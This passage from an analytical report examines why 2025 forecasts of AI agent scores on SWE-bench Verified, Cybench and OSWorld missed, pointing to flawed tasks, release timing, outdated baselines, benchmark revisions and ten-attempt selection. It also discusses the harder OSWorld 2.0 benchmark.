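Agents also failed tasks without flaws. GPT-5.2 can't have scored above the record of 80.9%, so it failed at least 95 tasks. If it passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, 51 of its failures were on flawed tasks and at least 44 were on sound ones. To reach the forecast of 88%, it could have failed only 60 tasks, so with 51 failures on flawed tasks, it could have failed only nine of the 418 sound ones. The 31 successes may come from several runs, in which case the flawed tasks account for more of the failures in any single run.

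Task length doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. When OpenAI created the benchmark, its reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. An agent that failed only those 45 would score 91%. At least half of the failures at the end of 2025 were therefore on tasks estimated to take an hour or less, when METR was measuring time horizons of several hours.

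Some of the failures came from inconsistency. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 once each on every task, using the same plain scaffold. Opus 4.5 did best, with 76.8%, but 84.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the three. Gemini or MiniMax therefore solved about 38 of the 116 tasks that Opus 4.5 failed. An agent that could reliably tell a good solution from a bad one would have gained much of that difference. The program that *LLM-as-a-Verifier* used to choose among the three solutions reached only 78.2%.

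All three models failed the other 78 tasks, or 15.6% of the test. If their failures had been independent, the share that all three failed would have been only about 1.4%, so they evidently tended to fail the same tasks. The 15.6% is also close to the 16.4% of tasks that OpenAI judged to be flawed. The two groups of tasks may not be identical, but their similar sizes suggest that flawed tasks were a bigger obstacle than hard ones by the end of 2025. Difficulty still mattered, because better agents would have solved more of the sound tasks.

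### How much depended on release dates?

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI still gave 80.9% as the best score. The first known single-attempt score above that was Mythos Preview's 93.9% on 7 April, so agents apparently passed 85% and 88% on the same day. That was 97 days after the survey's forecast date for 88%, and just over seven months after AI 2027's date for 85%, the end of August 2025. If an agent reached these scores after OpenAI's statement but before 7 April, without much publicity, the survey's error could be as small as two months and AI 2027's just under six.

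The delay looked much longer before April. OpenAI noted that the record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or about one point a month. At that pace, agents would have reached 88% in late September 2026, almost nine months late, but one model's result then shortened the delay by two-thirds.

The size of the survey's miss was partly a matter of luck, because it depended on the timing of the same jump that made the fitted curve's date for 90% look so good. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the end of December, the survey's forecast would have been 5.9 points too low instead of 7.1 too high. With only those two possible results, a forecast of 88% would have missed by several points even if the forecaster understood the pace of progress perfectly. Epoch AI suggests that the miss "might even just be random chance" and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views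 much because of it. That advice seems right for their views on the pace of AI progress.

Luck explains the slow progress before the jump less well. Several companies released strong new models between August and February, and together they raised the record by only six points. A gain that small is about what one would expect, given that most of the unsolved tasks had faulty tests. Forecasters could have allowed for this by first checking a sample of the tasks that the best models kept failing.

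## Why did forecasters expect too little on Cybench and OSWorld?

The survey's median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench and 12.6 points too low on OSWorld. An outdated starting score may account for about half of the Cybench error. Much of the rest probably came from respondents who thought the tasks looked hard and didn't check how fast scores were rising. The official OSWorld result came from a system that attempted every task ten times, while the best single-attempt agent scored only about seven points above the forecast.

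### The outdated Cybench score

AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, achieved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues had missed the US AI Safety Institute's 45% result for OpenAI's o1. With 45% as the baseline, the gain ratio is about 2.2 instead of 1.74.

The higher ratio is a little unfair to the respondents, who would have adjusted their forecasts if they had known the correct starting score. If they had expected the same rise in log-odds from that score, their median forecast would have been about 71%, which is 11 points too low instead of 20. The error in log-odds would have fallen from 1.03 to 0.61. The correction would have helped less if many respondents chose a number intuitively, with little attention to the starting score.

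### Why respondents thought Cybench scores would stay low

Epoch AI made two guesses about what went wrong, based on the respondents' explanations. The first is that people described the benchmark as hard without extrapolating its past scores. Epoch AI couldn't see how they got from "hard" to a particular number. The survey's material listed the fastest human team's time on one task as almost 25 hours, which may have encouraged this focus on difficulty. But an agent can fail the seven hardest tasks out of 40 and still score above 82%. Extrapolation alone wouldn't have fixed the low forecasts, since the curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted reached only 66%.

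The second guess is that respondents overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high scores. Many thought that a good result on a security test would bring unwelcome scrutiny by suggesting that the model could carry out real attacks. However, respondents were predicting the best score from anyone, so one company willing to publish a high score was enough. The companies also didn't control all the information, as the institute's test of o1 shows.

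The respondents' other answers don't fit this worry very well. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, but only a 30% chance of a similar increase for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised both ratings. Epoch AI thinks the belief in corporate reluctance played a small part in the 30% forecast being too low, but points out that this belief should have lowered the forecasts for every kind of risk.

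The worry was partly justified, because progress on Cybench was hard to see for part of the year. In May 2025, o3 had no public Cybench score. OpenAI had instead published results on its own set of professional-level contest problems, where o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 58%. The same improvement in log-odds on Cybench, where o1 scored 45%, would have given o3 about 79%. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of problems differ, but it suggests that agents may have been close to the year-end result by spring. Binksmith and colleagues expected o3 to beat o1 on Cybench "by a considerable margin".

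A small prediction market came much closer than the survey, perhaps by luck. Manifold settled the sweepstakes version of its Cybench question in mid-February 2025, when seven traders gave a 62% chance to a score of 75% or more. Their prices imply a median of about 80%. But the prices of the six score ranges ranged only from 9% to 23%, and equal prices would have put the median at about 74%. So the traders may have been unsure, and the way the site divided the scale may have put their median close to the result.

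The forecast of 62% amounts to about 25 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 that Anthropic could run. The forecast was seven or eight tasks too low, which is more than the missing task or a lucky run could explain.

### Was OSWorld an engineering problem?

Respondents who gave high forecasts for OSWorld tended to see it as a set of engineering problems that researchers would solve with more time and effort. Those who gave low forecasts thought the tasks required multimodal skills (working with images as well as text), which language models tend to lack.

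The forecasters who expected low scores had evidence for their view. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had reported that the best model scored 12.24%, mainly because it struggled with "GUI grounding" and didn't know how to operate the applications. GUI grounding means finding the right place to click in a graphical user interface, with its windows, menus and buttons.

Past scores also gave little reason to expect more than 60%. The record had risen from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year. Had its log-odds kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached about 54% at the end of 2025. The median respondent therefore already expected progress to speed up, but by less than it did.

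Epoch AI thinks the forecasters who predicted low scores overstated the importance of vision, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. One of its researchers inspected every task for a separate review of the benchmark and found that about 15% require only a terminal, where the agent types commands as text. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and short Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. An agent can edit the file with a script, and the scoring program checks only the finished spreadsheet. Epoch AI suspects that few forecasters knew about this shortcut at the time.

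The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, though. Together, the two groups make up 45% of the tasks, so even an agent that passed all of them would have needed to pass half of the rest to reach 72.6%. Agents must therefore have become much better at using the screen as well.

Results from agents without a coding tool support this. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the results that the benchmark's maintainers have verified, lists 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 and 67.1% for an agent from the software company UiPath that December. Both had to work through the screen and beat the survey's median. Such agents can still run commands, however, by opening a terminal window with the mouse. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets although its scaffold had no coding tool.

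The low forecasters were right that general models had trouble with screens, but developers found ways to compensate. On its own, o3 scored 23.0% with up to 100 steps per task. When developers paired it with Jedi-7B, a specialised model that locates items on the screen, the pair scored 51.0%. Other scaffolds built around o3 reached 53.1% and 56.0%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues at Simular, a company that develops computer-use agents, also got a higher score by improving the company's scaffold while keeping GPT-5 as the model (*Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, 2025). Removing a separate planning layer raised the score from 48.8% to 57.9%. Adding a coding tool, which the agent could call when it judged that a script would work better than clicking, raised it to 62.6%. The new scaffold also cut the time per task from about 39 minutes to 15. The coding tool added about half as many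 points as the simpler planning, which is another reason to doubt that scripts explain most of the year's progress.

Specialists were surprised too. When Simular (2025) announced its record, its chief executive, Ang Li, said "even we didn't foresee this breakthrough arriving so soon". A company has a reason to call its own result a surprise, but the remark is consistent with the forecasts, which were also too low.

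### How much did the benchmark change?

The respondents forecast scores on one version of OSWorld, but AI Digest used results from another. XLANG Lab, which created and maintains the benchmark, describes the July 2025 revision in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people at the lab spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems.

XLANG Lab reports that its update mainly changed the scoring programs and that it rewrote task descriptions only when it had to, but Epoch AI found that the update affected most task instructions and that the lab had since changed another 10%. The lab asks developers to compare new results only with other new results.

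Some of the changes made the test easier. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the new scoring program accepts the answer whether or not the agent also changes the empty line between them. Other changes could make a task harder, such as a rule that the agent may use only an image editor's built-in features. According to a commenter on Manifold, when OpenAI's updated Operator agent got 42.9%, OpenAI complained about the scoring program and said the true score should be much higher.

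Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored up to 10 points higher on the new version than on the original, and OpenAI's agent scored up to 5 points lower. If the same shifts applied to the system that scored 72.6% on the new version, it would have scored roughly 63% to 78% on the original. The survey's median would still have been too low, by 3 to 18 points. These shifts come from models that scored below 40%, so they may not apply well to a much stronger agent.

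About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites, which adds a source of error that no forecaster could have predicted. A speed-testing site removed the download button that one task required, and a car-rental site began asking visitors to prove they were human. In another task, the scoring program looks for exact elements on a hotel-booking page, so a redesign would make the task impossible. Such changes mostly lower scores until someone repairs the task.

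The revision also makes it hard to tell when progress happened. The best score was 45.2% in mid-July 2025. Yutori lists a score of 60.8% by 4 August for CoACT-1, an agent that combines clicking with code. That is above the survey's forecast for the end of December and about four points below the AI 2027 scenario's prediction for the end of August. Part of the jump came from the new agent and part from the new test, but nobody seems to have run CoACT-1 on both versions to measure how much each contributed.

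### Ten attempts at every task

The final OSWorld result of 72.6%, corrected from 66.3%, came from Agent S3, Simular's improved scaffold, combined with a method for choosing the best of several attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt every task five times. Opus 4.5 then used the screenshots and actions from each attempt to write a short account of what the agent had changed. GPT-5 compared the ten accounts and picked the best attempt, and the official scoring program graded only that attempt.

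The system made ten complete attempts, each from the same starting point, and then chose between them. The trader on Manifold who defended the score had mistakenly thought that the ten branches shared a plan and that only one ran to completion. He was still right that the score isn't pass@10, and the difference is substantial. In a smaller test with two attempts from each model, at least one attempt succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, but the attempt that the judge chose succeeded on only 71.6%.

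Still, the system had an advantage over the human testers because it made ten attempts at each task and they apparently had one. It may also have exceeded AI Digest's limit on computing costs, which was a person's wages for the same task. With GPT-5, Agent S3 made about 35 calls to the model per attempt, so ten attempts would take around 350, plus the judging. Half of the tasks took people about two minutes or less. At $30 an hour, two minutes of work costs $1, so each call would have to cost less than a third of a cent to stay within the limit on those tasks. That seems very cheap for a call that includes a screenshot. AI Digest accepted the result, but a stricter resolver might have excluded it.

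The survey's error therefore depends heavily on which system counts:

| System, end of 2025 | Attempts per task | Score | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 66.0% | −6.0 points |
| UiPath's agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 67.1% | −7.1 points |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 10 | 69.9% | −9.9 points |
| Agent S3 with both models | 10 | 72.6% | −12.6 points |

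Nearly half of the official OSWorld error comes from repeated attempts. With one attempt per task, the forecast of 60% would have been moderately too low, by about as much as the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. The respondents could have allowed for repeated attempts, since the rules permitted any method that didn't use the official grades, but probably few thought of it.

The scoring program's errors also hid some progress. On 159 tasks, the ten GPT-5 attempts included both successes and failures, and the judge picked a successful one 78.4% of the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked the 35 tasks where it had apparently chosen wrongly. They concluded that most of those choices were correct and the scoring program had rejected valid solutions. Counting them would raise the GPT-5 system's overall score from 69.9% to 76.3%. But they describe checking only apparent failures,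 so they would have missed any solutions that the program wrongly accepted.

### Did agents reach the human level?

Simular announced that its agent had outperformed humans on OSWorld, with 72.6% against 72.36%. The difference is less than one task, and the two scores come from different sets of tasks. The human score comes from students who completed 267 of the original 369 tasks. Simular ran only 361, because the maintainers allow developers to leave out eight that need a Google Drive account. Its agent therefore completed about 262 tasks, which would be 71.0% of the full 369 if it had failed the other eight.

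The students also took the test before XLANG Lab revised it. *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that the two versions were interchangeable because skilled people score around 70% on both, but a commenter doubted that anyone had tested people again. The commenter was probably right, since the lab still used the original study's human score of about 72% when it released the new version. Some of the students' failures must have been due to unclear instructions and faulty scoring that the lab has since fixed, so the students would probably do better on the revised test.

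The students had basic computer skills but hadn't used the applications before, so someone who edits images or spreadsheets for a living should do considerably better. The agent's score shows that it could match beginners on short tasks when it had ten attempts and they had one.

### What OSWorld scores left out

Most OSWorld tasks are small parts of a larger job, such as adding page numbers to a document. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark of 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amounts in messy receipts, and checking them against emails and bank records. It must also respond to a message that arrives while it is working, and notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

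Claude Opus 4.8 did best at the launch in June 2026, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, compared with its earlier score of 83.5% on the revised OSWorld. Its average partial score was 54.8%. Agents failed mainly because they forgot instructions, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Weak vision and poor coding were lesser problems. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

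An agent can be reliable on short tasks and still fail most long ones. If a 1.6-hour task consisted of 48 independent two-minute steps, an agent would need to get each step right about 96.8% of the time to complete 20.6% of the tasks. With a success rate of 83.5% per step, it would complete almost none. This is only a rough illustration, because real work isn't so neatly divided and agents can sometimes repair an early mistake.

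The low scores have since risen. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 now fully completes 44.3% of the tasks and has a partial score of 77.7%, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 fully completes 39.3%. Opus 5 did best at the highest effort setting. At the next three settings down, it completed between 33% and 37% of the tasks and didn't improve steadily with more effort, so differences of a few points may be noise.

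The maintainers measured 83.4% for Opus 5 on the older test, almost exactly the score reported for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 completed more than twice as many long tasks as Opus 4.8, but the two scores on the older test, which may come from different set-ups, don't reflect that improvement. Epoch AI treats OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark, so results on the new version can't show whether the 2025 forecasts were right.
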